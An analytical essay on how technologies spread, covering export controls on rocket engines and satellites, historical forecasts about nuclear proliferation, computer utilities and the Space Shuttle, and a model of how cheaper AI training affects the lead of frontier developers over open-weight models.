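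Russia's sale of rocket engines to India provides unusually good evidence that American pressure delayed the spread of a technology. In 1991 India agreed to buy engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on the Indian and Russian space agencies involved, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines but not the technology. India flew the Russian engines from 2001 and first flew its own successfully in January 2014. India might have needed many years even with Russian help, so the gap can't all be attributed to American pressure. The pressure also did little to hold back Indian missiles. Liquid hydrogen is impractical for a weapon that must stand ready to fire, and India had already tested a medium-range missile in 1989.

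In the early 1990s Argentina cancelled a missile it had been developing with Egypt and Iraq, and South Africa gave up its space launcher soon afterwards. Both were short of money and wanted better relations with the United States, which made them more responsive to American pressure. North Korea did not join the Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987, and sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. Since 1987 only four more states have reached orbit with their own rockets: Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea. The spread was slow, but Israel was nearly ready when the regime began, and few countries had a strong reason to pay for a launcher when they could buy launches from others.

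After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, American companies helped investigate the failure, and Congress feared their advice would improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 the American government treated commercial satellites and their parts as munitions. Manufacturers needed State Department approval to sell them, and often even to discuss technical details with customers in allied countries.

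US export rules largely closed China's launch business to Western satellites, since most contained American parts. The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by building satellites it described as free of controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2005. This workaround ended after US authorities found that an American supplier had exported controlled parts without permission. Thales Alenia then moved a satellite for Turkmenistan from a Chinese rocket to SpaceX's Falcon 9, which launched it in 2015.

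The American export rules did not stop China from becoming the second-largest launching country, because it had its own satellites to launch. American satellite makers' share of world sales fell from roughly 60% in the late 1990s to 40% a decade later, according to industry estimates. A weak market and growing European skill also contributed to that fall. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that treating widely available satellites as munitions put American manufacturers at a disadvantage without a noticeable benefit to security. The government moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export rules in 2014 but kept the ban on sending them to China.

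### When controls worked

Controls worked best when a buyer needed something that very few suppliers made and those suppliers agreed not to sell it. India could not easily replace Russia as a source of hydrogen engines. China could not launch most Western satellites while they depended on American parts. But the American rules also created a competitor by giving Alcatel a reason to avoid those parts. A country runs this risk when it restricts goods that its allies can learn to make.

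Export controls also worked better when officials could recognise the goods. A large rocket engine or a 1980s supercomputer has few uses and few buyers, so an order for one attracts attention. Valves, inverters and desktop computers have thousands of ordinary customers. Officials can check suspicious orders but not every sale, and smugglers can route goods through countries that check very little.

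Even a perfectly enforced control could fail if a substitute for the controlled technology was available. Computer clusters replaced supercomputers for many tasks, and Iraq surprised most observers in the 1980s by pursuing electromagnetic enrichment, an old method that the United States had abandoned. Other substitutes take much longer to develop. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* recounts that the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on laser enrichment before dropping its programme in 1999. Technical difficulty has so far done more than export controls to keep lasers from replacing centrifuges.

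A delay also sets a rival back more when the rival needs the newest technology. A laboratory that got a supercomputer three years late could fall far behind, because its competitors would have much faster machines by then. A three-year delay in building a centrifuge plant only postpones the first bomb, because a basic 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for one. Governments gain more from that delay if they use it to change the other country's reasons for wanting the weapon.

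## Did people at the time foresee what would spread?

American officials tried to keep centrifuge designs secret in 1960 because of a forecast of how soon other countries could build an enrichment plant. Computer companies and NASA also planned around forecasts. Forecasters were generally better at predicting what a machine or a country would be able to do than how people would choose to use the technology.

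### Union Carbide's estimates

In 1960 the contractor Union Carbide estimated how long countries at three levels of industrial development would need before they could make weapons material with centrifuges. *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) updated the study after the company had built its own centrifuges. The "Nth power" was the next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive gives the results of both studies and some of their example countries.

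| Industrial level | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited | Brazil, India, Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Very low | Cuba, Egypt, Pakistan, Peru | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

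Only three of these ten countries later built nuclear weapons, and of those only Pakistan relied on centrifuges. West Germany, Sweden and Japan developed centrifuges, as the studies said they could, but none made a bomb. Brazil now enriches uranium for reactor fuel.

Israel and India made their first weapons from plutonium. Levin and colleagues had expected a country with limited industry to prefer plutonium if it wanted a small secret arsenal, because the necessary information was already public. They thought access to advanced centrifuge designs might lead such a country to choose uranium enrichment instead.

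Pakistan also fits the forecast fairly well. A. Q. Khan brought the Dutch designs home at the end of 1975, and Pakistan probably had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, close to the nine years in the table. It depended on foreign designs and equipment, as both studies predicted such a country would. Iran took much longer. It began work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s and got help from Khan's network, but did not enrich uranium in a full cascade until 2006. The 1964 figures were minimum times, so Iran does not contradict them, but they were a poor guide to how long a real programme would take.

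Levin and colleagues may have overestimated the cost. They estimated that a small weapons facility would cost about $43.5 million, or roughly $330 million in 2014 money, plus $4.5 million a year to run. They wrote that a country with little industry would have to be "highly motivated" to pay that much, though better centrifuges might cut the cost by up to 75%. Kemp later estimated that a small plant could cost as little as $20 million. His figure covers only enrichment, and probably half the output, so the two estimates are not directly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap.

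Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the choice of machine. Levin and colleagues did not consider Zippe's original centrifuge feasible even for a small plant, and based their costs on more advanced models. Kemp's estimate assumes the simple machines that most programmes started with. American engineers had good reasons to want a better machine, but a simple one could be enough for a government that needed one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

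Algie Wells of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. That was a good estimate of capability, since 31 countries eventually built some kind of plant that could contribute to making bomb material, but it would have been far too high as a forecast of how many countries would have the bomb.

Officials could also underestimate a determined country. C. L. Marshall, the Commission's director of classification, thought China would not have gaseous diffusion technology for many years, but China was already building a diffusion plant at Lanzhou. It finished the plant in 1963 and tested a uranium bomb the next year.

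In 1960 the Commission had a General Electric study forecasting that the United States could have a commercial centrifuge plant within five years that would match the government's enrichment prices. The country did not get one until 2010, and the European company Urenco built it. General Electric may have been too optimistic about the engineering, but the government also had little reason to replace diffusion plants it had already paid for.

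### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, if the talks failed, the number of nuclear powers could grow from four to ten by 1970 and to "15 or 20" by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then said there could be as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s.

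In 1970 there were five declared nuclear powers, and Israel had probably become an undeclared sixth. India's test in 1974 brought the total to seven. There are nine today, and the number has never reached the ten that Kennedy feared there would be by 1970.

Kennedy did not explain where his figures came from, but they are close to Wells's count of countries with the necessary skills. Anyone who used such a count to predict the number of nuclear powers would have assumed that every country able to build a bomb would choose to. Kennedy's argument was also about ability. He correctly pointed out that after 10 or 15 tests a country might have a weapon far weaker than the superpowers' but still two or three times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. This explained why a latecomer would not need to match the leaders, but it did not show that 15 countries would want to try.

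Kennedy was also giving a conditional warning, and it may have been correct if the danger passed because people acted on it. Governments signed a test-ban treaty in August 1963, but it allowed underground tests, and France and China refused to join, so the treaty seems unlikely to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons on its own. Alliances and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty are more likely causes, though no one can say how many nuclear powers there would have been without them. Kennedy also had a reason to stress the danger, because he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any test-ban treaty.

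### The computer utility

In the 1960s many computer experts expected a few large centres to sell computing to everyone else, as power stations sell electricity. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed the idea in a 1961 speech quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011). He said that subscribers might "someday" share a very large system and pay only for the capacity they used.

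Other forecasters gave dates. In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that in 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to have its own computer as its own steam-generating plant. Only organisations with extraordinary needs would keep their own computer, according to the extract in *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016). *History of Computer Communications* recounts that General Electric based its strategy on almost the same prediction. When the company sold the rest of its American computer business to Honeywell in 1970, it kept time-sharing. Business Week expected the time-sharing market to grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion in five years.

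The forecasters had sensible reasons. Under Grosch's law, a big computer did each calculation more cheaply than a small one, and in 1966 Lee Selwyn wrote in a management journal that economies of scale were becoming "more and more pronounced". It also made sense for many firms to share the work of scarce programmers. Electricity and telephone service were already supplied through large shared networks.

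In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) examined the comparison between computing and electricity more carefully than most. He calculated that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions on a large computer. But that price left out communication, programming and overhead. Splitting a computer among many small users took up so much of its time that the real cost could be several times higher. He thought new machines designed for sharing would largely solve this problem.

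Greenberger also concluded that the utilities would form either a regulated monopoly or a private industry controlled by one or two giant firms. He reasoned that computing cannot be stored, so a supplier has to buy enough equipment for the busiest hour of the day. The supplier also has to write a huge supervising program, which might be useless on any other machine.

The cost of communication was a more lasting obstacle. Baran (1968), in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility*, warned that it made up more than half the cost of some planned systems. Even free computing would have cut the total cost of those systems by less than half. The telephone network suited long conversations, but a person at a terminal sent short bursts of data with long pauses between them. American regulations stopped users from sharing a line to use it more efficiently.

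Personal computers destroyed the time-sharing business in the early 1980s. A regular customer might pay $300 a month for time-sharing, so a personal computer that cost $3,000 with its screen and disk drives would pay for itself in ten months. It also needed no telephone line and responded at once. In 1987, when Drucker's 20 years were up, large companies had their own mainframes and were buying personal computers by the thousand.

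The forecasters projected future costs from those of large shared machines. They correctly expected computing to become much cheaper, but assumed that people would keep buying time on such machines. Once a small machine could do an ordinary job for a few thousand dollars, its owner no longer cared that a large one cost less per calculation.

They were much better at predicting what people would do with computers. Greenberger described shopping from home, credit cards that a shop could check instantly, insurance priced for each customer and a stock exchange without human specialists on the trading floor. Drucker thought shops could sell a device that cost as much as a television and gave children all the information they needed for school. Both expected ordinary people to use computers, but through a terminal connected to someone else's machine.

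Greenberger thought online services might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. About 42% of American households had internet access at home in 2000, whereas roughly four-fifths had a telephone when he wrote. Home internet access reached four-fifths of households around the mid-2010s, about 15 years later than he had suggested. Most of the households online in 2000 used their own computer.

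### How far the cloud bore it out

Cloud computing has since revived much of the plan. In 2014, only 17.8% of businesses in the European Union paid for cloud services, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026). Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that the share had reached 53% by 2025, and 85% among large businesses. Three companies receive most of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, close to the one or two giants that Greenberger expected.

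Businesses counted in these figures may still have their own computers. Eurostat counts any business that buys a cloud service, and 85% of those businesses use it for email. A firm that rents mailboxes and keeps everything else in its own building counts the same as one with no servers. Even MIT Technology Review, which urged companies in 2011 to move almost everything to the cloud, assumed they would still buy PCs and laptops for their staff.

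In the 1960s customers were supposed to save on the machine itself, but many cloud customers could easily afford the machine and are paying to avoid looking after it. In the magazine's email example, a basic server cost less than $300 and the complete system for a department of 50 people cost at least $3,250, while renting the same service cost $6,000 a year. The magazine still recommended renting, because a company that runs its own system also has to pay people to manage it, keep up with security updates and cool the room.

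McCarthy's prediction has therefore come partly true, while Drucker's had not come true by the date he set. McCarthy gave no date, so nothing that happened in the 1980s could have proved him wrong. But a company that invested in time-sharing in 1970 because of such a forecast would have had to survive for more than 30 years to benefit.

### The Space Shuttle

When President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in 1972, NASA expected it to make about 580 flights between 1979 and 1990, or 48 a year. It expected each flight to cost about $10.5 million in 1971 dollars, or roughly $56 million in 2010 dollars.

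| | NASA's plan in 1972 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights by the end of 1990 | About 580 | 38 |
| Flights per year | 48 | 9 in the busiest year, 1985 |
| Time to prepare an orbiter for its next flight | 2 weeks | 50 days at best |
| Cost per flight (2010 dollars) | $56 million | About $450 million by NASA's own later figure |

The planned $10.5 million per Shuttle flight excluded development costs, so NASA's later figure of $450 million is a fairer comparison than the programme's overall average of $1.5 billion. That is still eight times what NASA promised, after adjusting for inflation.

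The low price depended on the high flight rate. NASA estimated that development would cost $5.15 billion in 1971 dollars, which is about $9 million per flight over 580 flights but $38 million over the 135 that the Shuttle actually made. The cost of the permanent workforce is also divided among flights. If it is $3 billion a year in 2010 dollars, each flight's share is $600 million at five flights a year and $63 million at 48.

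NASA would not have met the promised price even with 48 flights a year, because $63 million is already more than the $56 million that was supposed to cover everything. It would also have needed more staff to fly that often. But most of the gap between promise and result in this example comes from flights that never took place.

When NASA forecast demand for the Shuttle, it assumed that the Shuttle would carry nearly every American civilian, military and commercial satellite, and that low prices would encourage people to launch more. This reasoning was circular, because the Shuttle would be cheap if it flew often, but customers would fill that many flights only if it was cheap. NASA also needed a long list of missions to justify the cost of development, so it had a reason to believe the highest figures.

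NASA correctly predicted that engineers could build a winged spacecraft that would reach orbit, land on a runway and fly again, but it underestimated how much work the spacecraft would need between flights. This was an error about capability, and NASA got it as badly wrong as it did demand. Each orbiter took at least 50 days to prepare, so a fleet of four could not have flown 48 times a year even if customers had wanted that many flights.

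In 2022 SpaceX passed 48 launches a year, the rate NASA had planned for the Shuttle half a century earlier. SpaceX used a simpler rocket, flew most missions without a crew, and generated most of the demand with its own satellites. NASA had correctly expected that reusable rockets could bring costs down, but the Shuttle was unable to do so.

### Why these forecasts are not a fair sample

Kennedy and the people who predicted the computer utility are still quoted because their predictions were striking, while forecasts that turned out roughly right are easier to forget. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush predicted that future calculating machines would be electrical, very fast, adaptable to many kinds of work and controlled by instructions, though he did not assume that they would store their programs internally. Greenberger judged in 1964 that these predictions were almost perfect. Bush was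 forecasting capability, but his success and the counterexample of the Shuttle are too little evidence to show whether such forecasts are usually reliable.

Many of the forecasters also had something to gain from their forecasts. General Electric was selling time-sharing, NASA was asking for money and Kennedy was seeking support for a treaty. The numbers they gave in public may differ from what they would have estimated in private.

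A fairer test would use forecasts that an organisation made regularly, whether or not they became famous. From 1957, the CIA coordinated a series of National Intelligence Estimates on which countries might get nuclear weapons. A historian could score every prediction in that series against what each country later did, counting the countries that could have built a bomb separately from those that did.

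## Does cheaper access to older AI capability weaken the frontier developers' lead?

Within a few years of a new AI capability appearing, better chips and methods usually let many more developers afford to train a model that has it. The largest developers benefit from the same improvements and also spend more each year, so they can stay ahead as older capabilities spread. Even so, most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only three to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access.

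### The access effect and the performance effect

The model by Pilz and colleagues, in which a developer's investment i determines the performance p of its AI system, has two steps:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The investment buys b computing operations. The function f_h improves when chips get cheaper or faster, and f_a improves when the training method gets more performance from the same number of operations.

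When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). If efficiency doubles, for example, a laboratory can match last year's model for half the price or spend the same amount to train a better one.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with a new capability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw. The company can train such a model later, and the individual later still. By then the large investor has a much better model. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and then spread.

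The model treats performance as measurable, for example by how accurately a system predicts the next word. Performance rises smoothly, but a useful capability can appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold. A developer with a small lead in performance may therefore be the only one with a certain capability until others pass the same threshold.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers use only AI models they trained themselves. None of these assumptions is true of AI today, and Pilz and colleagues later relax each one.

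### A billion-dollar training run

Suppose the leading developer spends $1 billion training a model. The cost of matching that model then falls by a factor of four each year, while the leader spends 2.5 times as much on each year's new model as on the last.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching the original model | $1 billion | $250 million | $63 million | $16 million |
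| Leader's spending on its newest model | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $16 billion |
| Leader's spending divided by the cost of matching | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A developer with $16 million can train a model that cost $1 billion three years earlier, but by then the leader is spending a thousand times as much. The leader's new model will not be a thousand times better, because each extra dollar usually adds less performance than the one before.

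The gap is easier to picture as a delay. If a follower always spends a fraction s of what the leader spends, its delay in years is

L = log(1/s) / log(ge)

where g is the yearly growth in spending and e is the yearly gain in efficiency. In the example, ge is 2.5 × 4, or 10. A follower with half the leader's budget is less than four months behind, one with a tenth is a year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind. Faster progress shortens these delays, but the leader still reaches every level first.

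A developer whose budget never grows falls further behind. With a constant $16 million, it lags the leader's first model by three years and the model the leader trains a year later by about three years and eight months.

### How fast training gets cheaper

A fourfold yearly fall in training costs is close to what two published estimates together imply. Research cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months.

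The second estimate is very uncertain, though. Ho and colleagues estimated that each halving takes 5 to 14 months. After three years, matching the $1 billion model would cost about $60 million at the slow end of that range and $2.4 million at the fast end. In December 2025, another group led by Ho published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combined many tests into a single scale of capability. It estimated faster progress than most earlier work, but its range was so wide that it did not rule out the older figures.

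Small developers may also gain less than large ones from the same research. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations they tested on small models, together with others from published research, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods whose efficiency gains grow with model size, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

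Data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, allow a rough check. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' results on many tests, and the institute also estimates how many operations developers used to train some of the models.

| Model | Release | Training operations (trillion trillion) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
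| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek illustrate the performance effect. Its December 2025 model used only about a quarter more computation than its model from a year earlier, but scored 13 points higher. The newer model also scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computation.

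However, the largest investor does not always lead. If Epoch's estimates are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Both estimates are speculative, but weaker methods or data can evidently erase an advantage in spending.

### What frontier developers spend

The example's other assumption, that spending grows 2.5-fold a year, also has some support. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier, much lower estimate, in which spending doubles every two years. At that rate, a leader that starts at $1 billion would spend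 $2.8 billion after three years, not $16 billion.

Even the cost of a single model is hard to establish. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's life that training used up, while press reports put the cost at up to $100 million. The lower figure is closer to what a developer pays if it owns its chips. A developer that rents them also pays for the owner's profit and the time the chips sit idle.

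Data centres cost far more than the training runs inside them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Heim and two co-authors, 2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware. If the trend continued, the leading system at the end of 2026 would contain over $20 billion. A three-month training run on a $20 billion system that lasts four years takes a sixteenth of its life, worth $1.25 billion. The developer can use the rest for other training runs, experiments and serving customers, but someone has to pay the full $20 billion in advance.

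The price of a training run also leaves out the large cost of experiments. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and unreleased models. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run, as the company pointed out. A newcomer might need only the final run if it already knew exactly what to do, but otherwise it would need many others to find the right method.

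Developers disclose less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI gives no training figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the leading closed models of early 2026. The best evidence about frontier cost is therefore several years old, and outsiders cannot tell whether spending on single training runs has kept growing at the earlier rate or has shifted to experiments and running finished models.

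### Prices per token and per task

Most customers never train a model, so the price of using one matters more to them than the cost of training one. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs. If the price per token falls by four-fifths but a new model writes ten times as many tokens to work through the same problem, the task costs twice as much.

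*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) avoided this problem by comparing the cost of running whole tests. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the gains from better methods, it looked only at open-weight models, whose prices include less profit, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. That left about a threefold improvement each year, close to the older estimates for training.

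Earlier in 2025, Epoch had found much faster declines in the price per token, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. Measuring price per token rather than per task probably explains part of the difference. The fastest declines in Epoch's data were also recent, so they may not have lasted.

Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones with similar abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares pairs of closed and open models on cyber tasks that both could always solve. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

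These results also show that prices per token can overstate the savings from a cheaper model. In AISI's longer tests, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 71-fold difference. The difference in cost per task was only 45-fold, which suggests that DeepSeek's model needed more tokens to do the same work.

Newer open-weight models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* gives its average cost per task as $0.95. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.06 and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $2.75, so Kimi K3 was only about 10% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. As open developers train larger models to keep up, those models also cost more to run.

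### How far open-weight models trail

The most careful general estimate, from Epoch AI, is that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better, and counted the days since then.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It used a lenient threshold, counting an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the leader's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5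 and GPT-5.5.

AISI found a similar lag in hacking skills in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched a model released almost seven months earlier on this test. The lag was shorter than in 2025, when it was six to ten months, but AISI used only a few simulated networks and did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

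The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported longer lags for general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

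Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can adjust a model to tests that anyone can see, and Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large as public tests suggested. If the same were true of Epoch's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. The private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may not run the open models at full quality.

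Leading companies also wait longer to release their models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a closed developer holds each model back for three months and an open one releases immediately, a four-month gap between public releases of comparable models means the open developer is seven months behind.

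The release of Kimi K3 led some observers to conclude that the gap had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Flanders-China quotes, thought the lag was down to weeks.

Government tests a week later showed that an open model that leads in designing websites can still be far behind in a harder skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so on about 20.

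In late 2026, estimates of how far open-weight models lagged the closed frontier still differed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, partly because their developers were losing access to rented American chips. It reported a score of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on one widely used index, against 65 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

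Artificial Analysis, the company behind that index, had recently rebuilt it so that developers could not train on most of the questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The wider gap may therefore come partly from a better test and partly from new closed models.

In June Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the same index's past results and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day that Raschka put it at 93 days. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously. Across 18 tests he found that the lag averaged just under five months and had barely changed, so the index had exaggerated the trend. The model predicts a stable lag when leader and followers increase their spending at the same rate.

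### Using a model without being able to train one

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that anyone can download GLM-5.2, alter it and sell services based on it, but that Z.ai has not disclosed the model's training data or the methods specific to it. Someone with a copy can adapt it to a new purpose at modest cost, but could not train a successor without the data, staff and budget.

Owners of a copy don't depend on the developer for access, but they need suitable hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-centre chips, which most individuals would have to rent. Smaller models that run on a good home computer take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch found that they matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

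Developers cannot recall an open model once it is released, and AISI points out that users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. The months between the release of a closed model and the arrival of an open equivalent therefore give defenders time to fix weaknesses that either model could find, but that time can be too short. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

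The future supply of open models depends on a few developers that can afford to train them and choose to give them away. These developers can also delay a release. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model.

Some developers that release open models have kept some of their best ones closed. Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through its own service. Alibaba has released many open models but offers Qwen3-Max, one of its largest, only as a paid service. If enough developers did this, existing copies of open models would remain available, but the lag between open models and the frontier would grow by a month for every month without a better open release.

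### Performance ceilings

The leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leader is near the ceiling, further progress hardly improves its results but still makes the same performance cheaper for everyone else.

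CAISI's results suggest that some harder tasks have reached this point. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, about the same as three leading closed models, which scored between 97.1% and 100%. It still trailed them by a wide margin on a private test that required models to rewrite programs in another programming language, scoring 41.7% while they scored between 60.7% and 80.1%.

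Even after models reach the top score on a test, a better model may be more useful. Mathematicians have harder problems than those in a high-school competition, and customers may find new uses for a better model. But many customers have ordinary tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. If an open model and a closed one can both do a company's work reliably, the company has little reason to pay two or forty times as much for the closed one, unless it values support, security or convenience.

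In some work, there is no ceiling on useful performance because customers are paying to outdo an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of lawsuits and financial trading, where a slightly faster firm can take nearly all the profit from an opportunity. A trading firm gains little from a model that was the best in the world six months ago if its rivals use today's best. Among customers like these, cheaper access to older capability hardly weakens the frontier developers' lead.

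### Winner-takes-all markets

A developer can also keep its customers after others have matched its model. It might build the model into office software that people already use, or spend its early profits on lowering its costs. Suppose a new model is clearly the best for four months and attracts a million customers who each pay $20 a month. If they all leave when a rival catches up, the developer earns $80 million from them. If they stay for three years because switching is inconvenient, it earns $720 million, which it can spend on the next model.

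Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that the leading companies' advantage results from how AI is now developed. Progress comes mainly from larger models, more data and more computing, so companies that invested early have better infrastructure and learn more from their users. On this view, the market would stay concentrated even if no company competed unfairly. The argument explains why entry is expensive, but it is mostly conceptual and does not show that one company will win.

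So far several companies have stayed close to the frontier. In the index that Tom's Hardware describes, OpenAI, Google and Meta had models ranked between Anthropic's leading model and the best Chinese one. Cloutier and colleagues also report growing competition for customers. This evidence fits a small group of rich rivals better than a market with a single winner, though competition within the group doesn't necessarily make it easier for other companies to join.

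### Proprietary methods

In the model, everyone learns of new methods at the same time, but leading developers now keep many of theirs secret. Pilz and colleagues expected this secrecy to widen the gap, with new methods spreading only through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent discovery. Some of the largest companies also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can.

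The lag between open-weight and frontier models has grown only slightly, even though leading developers have disclosed less and spent much more. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed.

Followers also seem to need far less computation than the model predicts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, a difference inside the margin of error. If the computation needed halves every eight months, Moonshot should have needed about 60% as much as OpenAI, but Epoch estimates that it used 9%.

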